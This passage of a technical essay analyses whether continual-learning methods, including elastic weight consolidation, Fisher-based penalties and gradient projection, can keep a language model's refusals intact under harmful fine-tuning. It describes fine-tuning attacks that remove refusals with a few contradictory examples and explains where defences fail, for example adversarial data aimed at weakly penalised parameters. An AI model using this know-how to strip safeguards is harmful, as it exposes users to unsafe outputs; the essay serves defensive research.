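These limits still allow safety training to be protected. With one safety task and one later task, k is 1, and db/ε is roughly the size of a training set for the safety task, which a provider can easily store. For the families of rules in the proofs, the limits rule out a learner that keeps a much smaller summary and still copes with every possible next task. Knoblauch and colleagues think this is why methods that store old examples tend to do better than methods that only penalise changes to the parameters. A penalty amounts to a guess about where the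 solutions to future tasks will lie, and an attacker can choose data for which the guess is wrong.

### From linear models to language models

Evron and colleagues connect their results to deep networks through the neural tangent kernel regime. A very wide network whose weights hardly change during training behaves almost like a linear model, with features fixed by its initial weights. The theorems for linear models apply in that regime, but none of the papers shows that a language model stays in it when someone fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals.

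The theorems also assume training to convergence on a squared error, while the ten-example attack on Llama 2 took five gradient steps and used the ordinary loss for predicting text. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* extends its fourth-root bound to linear classifiers, but only if a single classifier can separate the classes in all the tasks. That extension includes a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, in the limit where the penalty's strength approaches zero. Apart from this penalty, the bounds describe training without any protection against forgetting, so they don't show that consolidation, projection or rehearsal would fail on the same sequences.

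We can learn more about deep networks from the negative results than from the positive ones. Plain training can't preserve earlier tasks in every network and under every task order, because the sequence of small turns is a counterexample in linear networks. This doesn't show that a similar sequence exists for a particular language model. The positive results, which bound forgetting for cyclic and random orders, need a new proof to apply outside the linear setting. Evron and colleagues leave deep models as an open problem.

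The linear theory is too optimistic in one respect. Its bound on the damage from a single later task, a quarter of the maximum error, holds only under joint realizability, which means that one model can fit all the tasks exactly. Harmful examples that contradict the safety data break that assumption.

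## Checking whether the new task can contradict the old one

The damage from a later task depends on how similar its inputs are to the old ones and on whether the two tasks require the same answers. Near-identical inputs are among the safest when the answers match and the most damaging when they conflict.

### Two tasks that agree

Evron and colleagues measure the similarity of two tasks by their principal angles. Each task's inputs span a set of directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction from one set and a direction from the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on until one set has no directions left.

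Evron and colleagues prove that training on the second task causes no forgetting of the first, for any answers that a shared solution fits, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. At 0° the second task covers directions the model already gets right, and at 90° it changes only directions that the first task doesn't use. In between, forgetting after one pass over the two tasks is at most

½ cos²θ sin²θ

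where θ is the principal angle that makes this largest. The factor of ½ comes from averaging over both tasks, since the model has just fitted the second one perfectly. The expression peaks at 1/8 when θ is 45° and is only about 0.015 at 10°. Evron and colleagues point out that this fits an experiment by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which large neural networks forgot little when two tasks were either very similar or very different.

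Repeating the tasks changes the angle at which the model forgets most. After ten rounds of alternating between the two tasks, forgetting is largest at about 13°, because when the tasks are nearly parallel, each round brings the model only slightly closer to the shared solution.

A dataset of harmful requests looks very similar to a safety dataset, which also consists of them. If only similarity mattered, training once on the harmful dataset would do almost no damage.

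### The same input with the opposite answer

A very small example shows what goes wrong. Let task 1 be a single input x₁ with the correct answer +1, and let task 2 be a single input x₂ with the correct answer −1. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is a. The model starts with all its weights at zero and trains on each task until the error is zero. Evron and colleagues' update rule then gives:

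w₁ = x₁

w₂ = x₁ − (1 + cos a) x₂

The final model's output on x₁ is 1 − cos a (1 + cos a), when it should be 1. The squared error on task 1 is therefore

cos²a (1 + cos a)²

If task 2 had the answer +1 instead, the same steps would give cos²a (1 − cos a)².

| Angle between the inputs | Error on task 1 if the answers agree | Error on task 1 if they are opposite | Length of the shortest joint solution for opposite answers |
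|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 | None exists |
| 10° | 0.0002 | 3.82 | 11.5 |
| 45° | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.6 |
| 60° | 0.06 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

An untrained model, which outputs 0 for everything, has an error of 1 on task 1. A model that learns the opposite answer to the same input has four times that error, because it outputs −1.

The pattern isn't peculiar to tasks with one example. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, generates pairs of random tasks from hidden variables and controls two correlations separately. One, ρ_a, describes how similar the input features are, and the other, ρ_b, how similar the mapping from the hidden variables to the answers is. The expected error on the first task after training on the second is

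ρ_a² (ρ_a² − 2ρ_a ρ_b + 1)

With ρ_a = cos a, setting ρ_b to 1 or −1 gives the two error formulas above. Hiratani considers only correlations between 0 and 1 and excludes negative ones as "reversal learning", in which the first task trivially fails to help with the second. Even within that range, identical features with unrelated answers (ρ_a = 1, ρ_b = 0) give an error of 2, twice that of an untrained model.

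Hiratani also ran a version of the shuffled-pixel digit task. Performance on the first task stayed high when the pixels were shuffled between tasks, but fell below chance when the mapping from inputs to answers changed. A new shuffle makes the inputs dissimilar, which causes little forgetting even without a method to prevent it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' results on shuffled digits are therefore poor evidence about a task that keeps the inputs and reverses the answers.

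Different answers to the same input don't always conflict. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) gives the example of a network that first learns to tell odd digits from even ones, then digits up to 4 from larger ones. The same features serve both tasks, and a network with a separate output layer for each can answer both questions about every image. A language model has no second output layer for the customer's task, so it can't keep refusing a harmful request under the old task while complying with it under the new one.

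### When the joint solution is too long

In the example with opposite answers, a joint solution exists at every angle above zero. The model can output +1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂ by relying entirely on the difference between the inputs. But the smaller the difference, the larger the weights have to be. The shortest joint solution has length 1/sin(a/2), which is about 11.5 at 10° and grows without limit as the angle shrinks.

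This explains how near-duplicate inputs can be so damaging even though the factor cos²a sin²a is close to zero for them. The error on task 1 is that factor times the squared distance between the joint solution and the model after task 1. At a = 10°, the factor is only 0.029, but the squared distance is about 131, so the error is 3.8.

The assumption that a joint solution has bounded length therefore implicitly limits how much tasks can contradict each other. Evron and colleagues set the limit at 1, which is only a choice of units, but the errors in their theorems grow with its square. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* describes this scaling as "generally unavoidable". When the inputs and the joint solution have length 1, the bound of 10R²‖x*‖²/k from *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* guarantees expected forgetting below 0.01 after 1,000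 randomly ordered tasks. If the collection contains one pair of near-duplicate inputs, 10° apart, with opposite answers, the same guarantee requires about 132,000 tasks.

Alternating between the safety data and the customer's data works well when the joint solution is short, but it has the same problem. With opposite answers at 10°, the error on the safety task is still 2.2 after ten rounds, each ending with the customer's task. At 0°, the error is 4 after every round.

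*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) shows the milder case, in which the tasks conflict but one classifier can still fit all the data. It divides six data points between two tasks in two ways. In one division the tasks contradict each other and the model forgets, while in the other they align and training on one task improves performance on the other. In both cases, forgetting goes to zero as training cycles repeatedly through the tasks.

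*Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) describes joint realizability, meaning that one solution fits every task, as a common assumption and notes that it rules out "task collections with inherent contradictions". *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* justifies the assumption further by arguing that forgetting an old task may be beneficial when a new one contradicts it. That makes sense if the world has changed and the newer answer is correct, but a provider wants the model to keep refusing when a customer's data contradict a refusal. Some theorems drop the assumption by allowing random noise in the answers, though they then need stronger assumptions about the inputs. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a hostile dataset can give the wrong answer every time.

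### When no setting serves both tasks

If two tasks require opposite answers to the same inputs, no model can be right on both. In *PMF-CL*, Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) drop the assumption that the tasks share a solution and aim for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning a parameter setting where no task can improve unless another gets worse. They choose among such settings by minimising a weighted sum of the task losses. For linear regression, their method stores enough about each past task to reach the same solution as joint training, so the order of the tasks doesn't affect the result.

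This removes the advantage of coming last, but somebody still has to choose the weights. One option Nair and colleagues consider is to weight each task by its number of examples, which gives repeated tasks more weight. In the example with identical inputs, the error on the safety task is 4(1 − α)², where α is that task's share of the total weight. Equal shares give an error of 1 on each task. If a hostile customer supplies nine contradictory examples for every safety example, the error on the safety task rises to 3.24. A provider can instead fix the weights in advance, so that the customer can't gain influence by supplying more examples. The method is useful for describing the trade-off but impractical as a defence, because it also needs memory that grows with the square of the number of parameters, about 6 × 10¹⁹ numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model.

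Refusals fit this description closely. Suppose, to simplify, that a model either refuses a request, with probability p, or answers it. The usual training loss is −ln p when the correct response in the training example is a refusal and −ln(1 − p) when it is an answer. Both losses are about 0.69 at p = ½, and reducing one increases the other. The squared error in the linear example stops rising at 4 once the model has learned the opposite answer, but the loss on refusal examples has no upper limit. It reaches 6.9 when the model refuses only one request in a thousand.

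Most test requests differ from the ones in the attacker's data, so a model could usually satisfy both tasks in principle by answering the ten requests it was trained on and refusing all others. Fine-tuning doesn't find this solution. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, compliance spread to unrelated requests. The linear example suggests a reason. If the model represents harmful requests in similar ways, it would have to rely on small differences to separate the ten from the rest, and nothing in the attacker's data trains it to do so. None of these experiments measured the relevant angles, so this explanation remains an analogy.

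### Forgetting or conflict

On one view, the loss of refusals is ordinary forgetting, because refusals are learned features like any others and new training damages them when it changes the parameters they rely on. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) supports this view by arguing that training on any new task is implicitly an adversarial attack on the old one. The new task's gradients tend to line up with directions in which the old task's loss rises steeply, even though nobody intends this.

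After Alssum and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 5,000 clean maths problems without any protection, attacks on the model succeeded 66.0% of the time. None of the problems involved answering a harmful request, so a contradiction between the new task and the old one can't explain this result.

The same experiments also contain evidence for conflict. After training on 5,000 clean movie-review examples, the attack success rate was 6.2%, but it was 78.3% when a tenth of the examples were harmful. For the maths problems, the same change raised the rate from 66.0% to 76.7%. Ordinary forgetting therefore accounts for most of the damage on the maths task but very little on the movie reviews. Alssum and colleagues call safety and harmful content "contradictory objectives" and blame this conflict for the weaker results of A-GEM, a projection method. With A-GEM, the attack success rate on the maths task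 rose from 0.9% with clean data to 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested for conflict by computing the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the customer's task and the gradient of the safety loss. A negative cosine means that a small gradient step that improves one makes the other worse.

| Harmful share of the customer's data | Cosine between the two gradients |
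|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

A cosine of −0.16 is far larger in magnitude than the roughly 0.001 typical of two random directions in a space of a million dimensions. One would also expect the steady trend if harmful examples cause the opposition. Clean data can still be unsafe despite their cosine of 0.02, because many steps in a neutral direction can carry the model into a region where the safety loss curves upwards.

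However, two tasks can have opposed gradients without contradicting each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about the people in them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people, whose biographies didn't contradict the old ones. The gradients of the two tasks pointed in opposite directions at the start, and within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After further training on half of the old questions, the model answered about 96% of the other half correctly, so it still had the knowledge. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting", meaning that the model keeps what it knows but loses the ability to apply it to the task.

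"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" also classifies the loss of refusals as spurious, because ten examples were enough to restore them. The quick recovery suggests that the attack doesn't erase what the model learned about harmful requests. But the two tasks may still conflict, since the linear model with identical inputs also switches between +1 and −1 each time it is retrained. Until the refusals are restored, spurious forgetting is as dangerous to the model's users as real forgetting.

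Training on both tasks together distinguishes the two explanations better than gradients do. If training can find a solution that works well for both tasks, mixing in old examples should prevent most of the forgetting. It did in the biography experiment, where storing 20% of the old data raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 77%, with almost no loss on the new ones. If the data conflict, mixing can only improve one task at the expense of the other. Yi and colleagues tested a defence that adds 100 safety examples to a customer's dataset of 1,000 examples. The share of harmful replies was 3.1% when 5% of the customer's data were harmful and 37.5% when 25% were. We would not expect so steep a rise from forgetting alone, because the number of safety examples stayed the same and the number of harmless customer examples fell.

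Protection is possible even when the tasks conflict. In Alssum and colleagues' tests on the maths task, Dark Experience Replay kept the attack success rate at 4.8% with 250 stored safety examples against 1,500 harmful ones. Yi and colleagues used a different model and settings, so the results don't show which defence is better, but they do show that the number of examples on each side doesn't determine the outcome. A defence can succeed by keeping the model from learning the harmful part of the data. Standard continual-learning methods aren't designed to exclude that part, because they treat everything in the new task as worth learning.

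### Similarity between the safety data and the customer's data

The linear theory predicts that similarity between the refusal examples and the new task protects refusals when the answers agree and endangers them when the answers conflict. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied this similarity by safety-training versions of Llama 2 on refusals chosen to be as similar as possible to a later task, as dissimilar as possible, or random. They then fine-tuned each version on that task and measured the share of harmful replies.

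With 5,000 refusals and no further defence, the results for the two extremes were:

| Later task | 7B model, similar refusals | 7B model, dissimilar refusals | 13B model, similar refusals | 13B model, dissimilar refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 44.7% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 48.7% |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 76.3% |

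Similar refusals did worse in five of the six comparisons, by up to about 10 points. The exception was the smaller model trained on harmful examples, where similar refusals did better, though that difference nearly disappeared with only 1,000 refusals. Many of these gaps are small. The scores mostly move in steps of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 test requests, so a 5-point difference is about 15 replies. The evidence that similarity weakens refusals is reasonable for harmless data but weaker for harmful data, which defenders worry about most.

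It also doesn't test the linear prediction cleanly, because Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal state at the last token of the reply. That state depends on both the request and the answer, so we can't tell from a high score whether two examples agree or conflict. Their own explanation is that similar training more easily disturbs refusals learned from a narrow set of examples, which can happen without any contradiction.

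They suggest that providers keep their safety data private, compare each customer's dataset with several safety-trained models, and fine-tune the model least similar to it. That may help honest customers. But a filter for hostile customers that relied on similarity alone would treat extra refusals much like answers to the same requests, although only the answers contradict the safety training.

A filter would have to look for contradiction itself, and experiments on factual knowledge suggest that this is possible. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) compared updates that contradict what a language model already knows with those that only add to it. Contradicting 10 to 100 facts pushed accuracy on unrelated knowledge below 60%, while additions did little harm. Simple classifiers using the model's internal state or output probabilities distinguished new, familiar and contradictory facts with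 at least 95% accuracy. But nobody in those experiments was trying to hide the contradiction. A filter that compared a customer's data with the safety data request by request would also have passed the ten harmless-looking examples that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

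## Checking elastic weight consolidation outside its quadratic approximation

The penalty in elastic weight consolidation estimates how much a change in the parameters would raise the safety loss. A provider computes it once, after safety training, and then no longer needs the safety data. The estimate is usually good for small changes, but harmful fine-tuning tends to produce large ones. In the simple example below, the estimate for a large change is too low by a factor of about 70.

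### From Bayes' rule to a set of springs

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from probability theory. They treat training as a search for the most probable parameters given the data, so a low loss corresponds to a high probability. For safety training followed by one customer's job, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_safe, D_user) = log p(D_user | θ) + log p(θ | D_safe) + constant

The term log p(D_user | θ) is the negative of the customer's loss. The posterior after safety training, p(θ | D_safe), assigns a probability to every parameter setting given the safety data. A provider who knew this posterior exactly could delete the safety data and still get the same result as training on both datasets together. When the datasets contradict each other, that result is a compromise, so even the exact posterior would not guarantee refusals.

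Nobody can compute this posterior for a large neural network, so elastic weight consolidation uses a series of approximations to reach a usable formula. Huszár (2017) sets out these approximations one by one in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*.

It starts with the Laplace approximation, which assumes that the loss has no slope at θ_safe and keeps only its curvature there:

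−log p(θ | D_safe) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_safe)ᵀ H (θ − θ_safe) + constant

H is the Hessian at θ_safe. The quadratic approximation treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred at θ_safe, and it is good as long as the parameters stay where the curvature hardly changes.

Elastic weight consolidation then replaces the Hessian with N·F, where N is the number of safety examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. Computing F requires only first derivatives, and the resulting penalty is never negative. N·F is close to the Hessian when the model predicts the safety data almost perfectly, because the part of the Hessian that it omits is proportional to the prediction errors.

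The full matrix is too large to store for a language model, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, with one entry per parameter. This is accurate if each parameter affects the loss independently of the others. Finally, a strength λ that the trainer chooses replaces N. The trainer then minimises

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_safe,i)²

F_i sets how steeply the penalty grows as parameter i moves away from its old value. Alssum and colleagues used this formula in their tests on refusals.

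The derivation also implies a natural value for λ. If L_user is an average over the customer's examples, λ should be the number of safety examples divided by the number of customer examples. With 10,000 refusals and 5,000 maths problems, λ would be 2. In practice, trainers pick the value that works best on validation data, so λ ends up compensating for errors in the other steps. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) points out that a best-performing λ far from the natural value is a sign of a poor approximation.

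By that test, some approximations have been very poor. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, fine-tuned fact-checking models on a dataset about 200 times smaller than the original one. The derivation would give a λ of about 200, but they used 10 million. The penalty still reduced forgetting. The language model BERT scored 86.9% on the original task before fine-tuning, 78.8% after plain fine-tuning and 82.2% with elastic weight consolidation. With a penalty that weighted all parameters equally, it scored 79.9%.

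### Undoing a confident refusal

Suppose a model's probability of refusing a request is a logistic function of a single parameter θ, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Safety training has left θ at 6.9, so p is 0.999. The safety loss is −ln p, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The Fisher value is p(1 − p), or about 0.001.

A hostile customer now supplies the same request with an answer instead of the refusal. The loss on this example is −ln(1 − p), and training reduces it by lowering θ.

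| Probability of refusal | θ | Penalty with λ = 1 | Actual rise in safety loss | λ needed to stop training there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0 | 0 | No finite value |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 430 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.024 | 0.69 | 72 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.095 | 6.9 | 0.07 |

Training stops where the gradient from the customer's example, p, equals the opposing gradient from the penalty, λ × 0.001 × (6.9 − θ). At θ = 0 these are 0.5 and 0.0069λ, so training stops there if λ is about 72.

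With one refusal and one contradictory example, the natural λ is 1, and training stops only when the probability of refusal has fallen to 1.1%. If the provider used the actual safety loss instead of the penalty, training would stop at 50%. A λ of 72 therefore only makes the penalty match ordinary joint training.

Better estimates of the Fisher matrix would not help here, because the Fisher value in this model equals the Hessian exactly and a single parameter has no off-diagonal terms. The assumption of zero slope at θ = 6.9 is slightly wrong, but correcting it would add only 0.007 to the penalty at θ = 0. The rest of the error comes from assuming that the curvature at 6.9 applies everywhere, when at θ = 0 it is 0.25, about 250 times as high. A parabola cannot match the safety loss, which is almost flat where the model is confident, bends upwards around zero and then rises in a nearly straight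 line.

A provider can compensate with a large λ, but then the penalty is too high for harmless changes. With λ at 430, moving θ from 6.9 to 5.9 adds a penalty of 0.21, although the safety loss rises by only 0.0017 and the model still refuses 99.7% of the time. An honest customer whose task needs θ to move would therefore face a penalty more than 100 times the increase in safety loss.

Thorne and Vlachos ran an experiment that resembles this attack, but without hostile data. They took a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another and fine-tuned it on examples whose answer was always "contradiction". After plain fine-tuning, it gave that answer to everything, and its accuracy on the original task fell to just above chance. With a suitable penalty, it learned the new examples almost perfectly and lost less accuracy on the original task. But the new answers were correct, so they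 didn't contradict the original task as a hostile customer's data would.

### A second job on the same model

The derivation so far covers one task after safety training. For each further task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a separate penalty, anchored at the parameters the model had after that task. Huszár shows that this counts the early data twice. While the model learned the second task, a penalty was already pulling it towards its parameters from the first, so an anchor at the parameters it reached accounts for both tasks. The consistent method keeps a single penalty, anchored at the latest parameters, and adds up the penalty strengths from all tasks.

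The consistent method, Huszár's single penalty, preserves refusals less well than separate penalties do. Suppose λ is 72 and a hostile job has left the model in the logistic example refusing half the time. The customer then submits a second job with another contradictory example. With the single penalty, the probability of refusal falls to 29%. This is close to the 33% from joint training on one refusal and two contradictory examples, which is the result the method is meant to approximate. With separate penalties, the probability stays at 50%.

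Under Bayes' rule, a hostile training example counts as evidence about what the model should do, just as a refusal does. A provider can avoid this by keeping the anchor at θ_safe for every job and adding no penalty to preserve what customers have taught the model. In the example, this also holds the probability at 50%.

### How to compute the Fisher value

Implementations of elastic weight consolidation compute F_i in different ways, and papers rarely say which one they use. Van de Ven (2025) compared several in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. For each old example, the exact calculation squares the gradient of every possible output's log-probability and averages the squares, weighted by the outputs' probabilities. This requires a separate gradient for every possible output, so a faster version samples one output from the model. The "empirical Fisher"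 uses only the output in the training data. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, sum the gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign can cancel.

On a sequence of five image classification tasks, van de Ven measured an average accuracy of 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% without elastic weight consolidation. On an easier sequence the versions did equally well, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a provider can't safely copy λ from another paper.

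The choice between the exact and empirical Fisher matters much more for confident refusals. In the logistic example, the exact Fisher averages the squared slopes of both outputs, weighted by their probabilities. The refusal has a probability of 0.999 and a slope of 0.001, while the answer the attacker wants has a probability of 0.001 and a slope of magnitude 0.999, so almost all of the Fisher value comes from the answer. Safety data pair harmful requests only with refusals, so the empirical Fisher omits the answer and is one millionth instead of one thousandth. Holding the refusal probability at 50% then requires a λ of about 72,000.

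*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) proves the general version of this. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε, that example's contribution to the empirical Fisher shrinks in proportion to ε², so the examples the model fits badly dominate the total. When Wiest trained a small network on data with 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the diagonal's sum. In a safety dataset, the penalty would mainly protect the refusals the model was least sure of.

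Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additional safety training and computed the empirical Fisher on harmful requests paired with refusals. In most layers, its largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the steepest direction, was about 100 times smaller after the additional training. They describe this as a flatter safety geometry, but it may reflect confidence more than robustness, because the empirical Fisher in the logistic example also falls by a factor of 100 when the probability of refusal rises from 90% to 99%. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of versions with additional safety training from 0% to between 60% and 86%.

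Two recent repairs stop the penalty from vanishing as the model becomes confident. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reverses the sign of the model's output scores when computing each parameter's importance. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient with respect to the outputs. In the logistic example, either repair raises the stiffness to about 1, and training with λ at 1 stops at a refusal probability of 99.7%. But the penalty again applies to harmless changes, and the move from 6.9 to 5.9 now adds 0.5 nats.

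Liu and Chang reduced forgetting of the second task in a sequence of four vision-and-language tasks from 90.7% to 27.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the newest task. Wiest's method beat ordinary elastic weight consolidation by 2 percentage points on a sequence of image tasks and performed about as well on a language benchmark. In another of Wiest's image comparisons, Liu and Chang's method did worse than ordinary elastic weight consolidation (56.9% against 59.8%), so its advantage may depend on the model or the task. These were all ordinary task sequences, and neither paper tested data chosen to undo the earlier training.

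### Parameters that move together

Discarding everything off the diagonal causes a different error. Suppose that n parameters affect the safety loss only through their sum, and that the curvature of the loss with respect to the sum is c. Each parameter then has a Fisher value of c, so the penalty is right when only one of them moves. If all n move by δ in the same direction, the sum changes by nδ:

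actual rise = ½ c n² δ²

penalty with λ at 1 = ½ c n δ²

Suppose the old task's loss is quadratic in the sum of n parameters, and elastic weight consolidation penalizes each parameter's movement separately. If every parameter moves up by δ from the loss's minimum, the penalty is lower than the actual rise in loss by a factor of n. If half the parameters move up by δ and half move down, neither the sum nor the loss changes, but the penalty is the same as before.

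The two errors multiply. If refusal in the logistic example depended on the sum of 1,000 parameters, the penalty for reducing the probability of refusal to 50% would drop from 0.024 to 0.000024. Preventing that probability from falling further would require a λ of 72,000, even with the exact Fisher values.

Testing the penalty with random noise would not reveal this problem. If each parameter moves up or down by δ at random, the sum changes by only about √n·δ, so the expected rise in the loss is ½cnδ², which equals the penalty. The same holds for any quadratic loss when the changes are independent and have mean zero, because the off-diagonal terms then average to zero. A diagonal penalty can be accurate on average for random changes and still be wrong by a factor of n in one direction.

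If a customer's loss also depends on these parameters through their sum, its slope is the same for all of them, so gradient descent moves them together in the direction where the penalty is too low. Data that reverse the refusals cause this systematically because they act on the same combination of parameters that the refusals depend on, though benign data can also cause it by chance.

The penalty then makes its own errors worse. Suppose the customer's loss has a constant slope g_i for parameter i. Training with the penalty stops when that parameter has moved by

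−g_i / (λF_i)

A parameter moves further when its Fisher value is lower, so if the estimate is 1,000 times too low, the parameter moves 1,000 times as far as it would with the correct value. This happens even if the customer doesn't intend it. An adaptive adversary could make it worse by choosing data whose gradients are concentrated on the parameters with the weakest penalties.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found some evidence of such errors in their own method. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Breakout and then added noise to its weights. Noise that was larger on parameters with low Fisher values did less damage than equal noise on every parameter, so the diagonal contains useful information about which parameters matter. But noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix should have done no damage, and it did as much damage as the noise shaped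 by the Fisher values. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". Random noise can therefore expose some errors, but not the much larger ones in specific directions.

In language models, changing the weights in a deliberately chosen direction can do far more damage than changing them in a random one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the model's score on a set of harmful requests unchanged. They then searched for the most damaging direction of the same length. Even the smallest step they plotted in that direction destroyed all the capabilities they measured, including refusal.

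Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared the directions in which three kinds of training had moved the model, after scaling them to the same length. The direction from the developer's own further training behaved much like random noise, and the direction from training on Alpaca did damage sooner. Ten steps of training on harmful data produced a direction along which refusals collapsed quickly while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up, even though nobody had searched for the worst direction.

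Their scores count only whether the model refuses, and when they measured probabilities instead, the changes were smooth. The logistic example behaves the same way, because the model refuses at least 99% of the time anywhere between 6.9 and 4.6. A provider who monitored only the refusal rate would see almost no change while the model moved towards the steep part of the loss.

### Better curvature estimates and Fisher-based defences

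Better estimates of the curvature would largely correct these errors for parameters that act together. Ritter and colleagues keep the interactions between weights in the same layer by approximating each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes the curvature with respect to its outputs. If the n parameters in the example above are the weights into a single unit whose inputs all equal 1, this approximation is exact. It still ignores interactions between layers.

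Ritter and colleagues trained a small network on 50 versions of the shuffled-pixel digit task. With the Kronecker approximation, average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost as high as after joint training. The best λ was 3, close to its natural value of 1. No λ they tried gave the diagonal version a comparable balance between old and new tasks.

There is some evidence that the curvature for refusals in language models is concentrated in a few directions. Guo and colleagues compared the 64 largest eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, the largest accounted for 49% of their sum for refusals and 27% for science questions. Such concentrated curvature usually involves many parameters acting together, which a diagonal penalty misses. It also suggests that a defence might need to protect only a few directions.

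*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignGuard-LoRA, a defence of this type. It splits each low-rank update into a part along the eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher with the largest eigenvalues and a remainder. A Fisher-weighted penalty restrains the first part, a separate penalty stabilises the remainder, and further terms discourage overlap between the two.

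Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on standard language benchmarks and tested it on 10,000 short prompts, half of them unsafe. They measured how often the model refused the unsafe prompts and how likely its replies were to be toxic. The method reduced the loss of safety by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar performance on the new tasks. One of the benchmarks, AdvGLUE, is adversarial, but its inputs are designed to mislead a language classifier, not to remove refusals, so the result is evidence about customers who are not trying to make the model unsafe. Das and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to the penalty strengths and the number of protected directions, and that computing the full Fisher matrix is infeasible for large models.

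Using eigenvectors accounts for parameters that move together, but the stiffness still comes from an empirical Fisher, which is tiny when the model refuses confidently. Das and colleagues define their Fisher with the gradient of the task loss, then check that changes along the selected directions reduce refusals. If a provider computed those gradients on a customer's data, a hostile customer would influence which directions the defence protects. Computing them on the provider's own safety data would avoid this.

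Even an accurate Fisher matrix can become outdated as the model changes. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues found that the largest safety eigenvalue in one part of the final layer had risen by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. A penalty computed before fine-tuning would have used the lower value throughout. They didn't test such a penalty, so it's unclear how much the outdated value would have weakened protection. Ritter and colleagues recomputed the curvature of all earlier tasks at the latest parameters and found no significant benefit, but their tasks were random shuffles of the same digits.

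Thorne and Vlachos recomputed their Fisher values before every pass through the new data. A provider can do the same only if it has kept some safety data, but avoiding the need for old data is one of the main reasons to use a penalty. With those data, the provider can also compute the safety loss directly at the current parameters. In the logistic example, this gives the true rise of 0.69 at θ = 0, while the quadratic approximation using the exact Fisher value at θ = 6.9 gives 0.024.

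## Checking gradient projection when the new task pulls toward protected directions

Under a consolidation penalty, a strong enough gradient from the customer's data can still move the parameters that matter for safety. Gradient projection prevents this by removing the part of each update that lies along the directions that matter for refusals. How well it works depends on whether it has found all the important directions and whether they are still the right ones later in training.

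### Three update rules

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, store examples of the old task. At each step, A-GEM computes the gradient on the customer's data, g_user, and the gradient on a random batch of stored refusals, g_safe. If their dot product is zero or positive, training goes ahead as usual, because a small step that helps the customer's task won't raise the loss on the batch. If it is negative, A-GEM replaces the customer's gradient with

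g̃ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

which is at right angles to g_safe. According to Alssum and colleagues, this ensures that the loss on the stored safety examples does not increase. That is true only to first order. After a step of size η, the loss on the batch is

L(θ − ηg̃) = L(θ) − η g_safe · g̃ + (η²/2) g̃ᵀHg̃ + …

The projection makes the term in the step size η zero, but the term in η² is positive if the loss curves upwards in the direction of the step. Halving η divides this error by four and doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves. With small enough steps, the total error becomes negligible, provided every step uses the whole memory rather than a sample.

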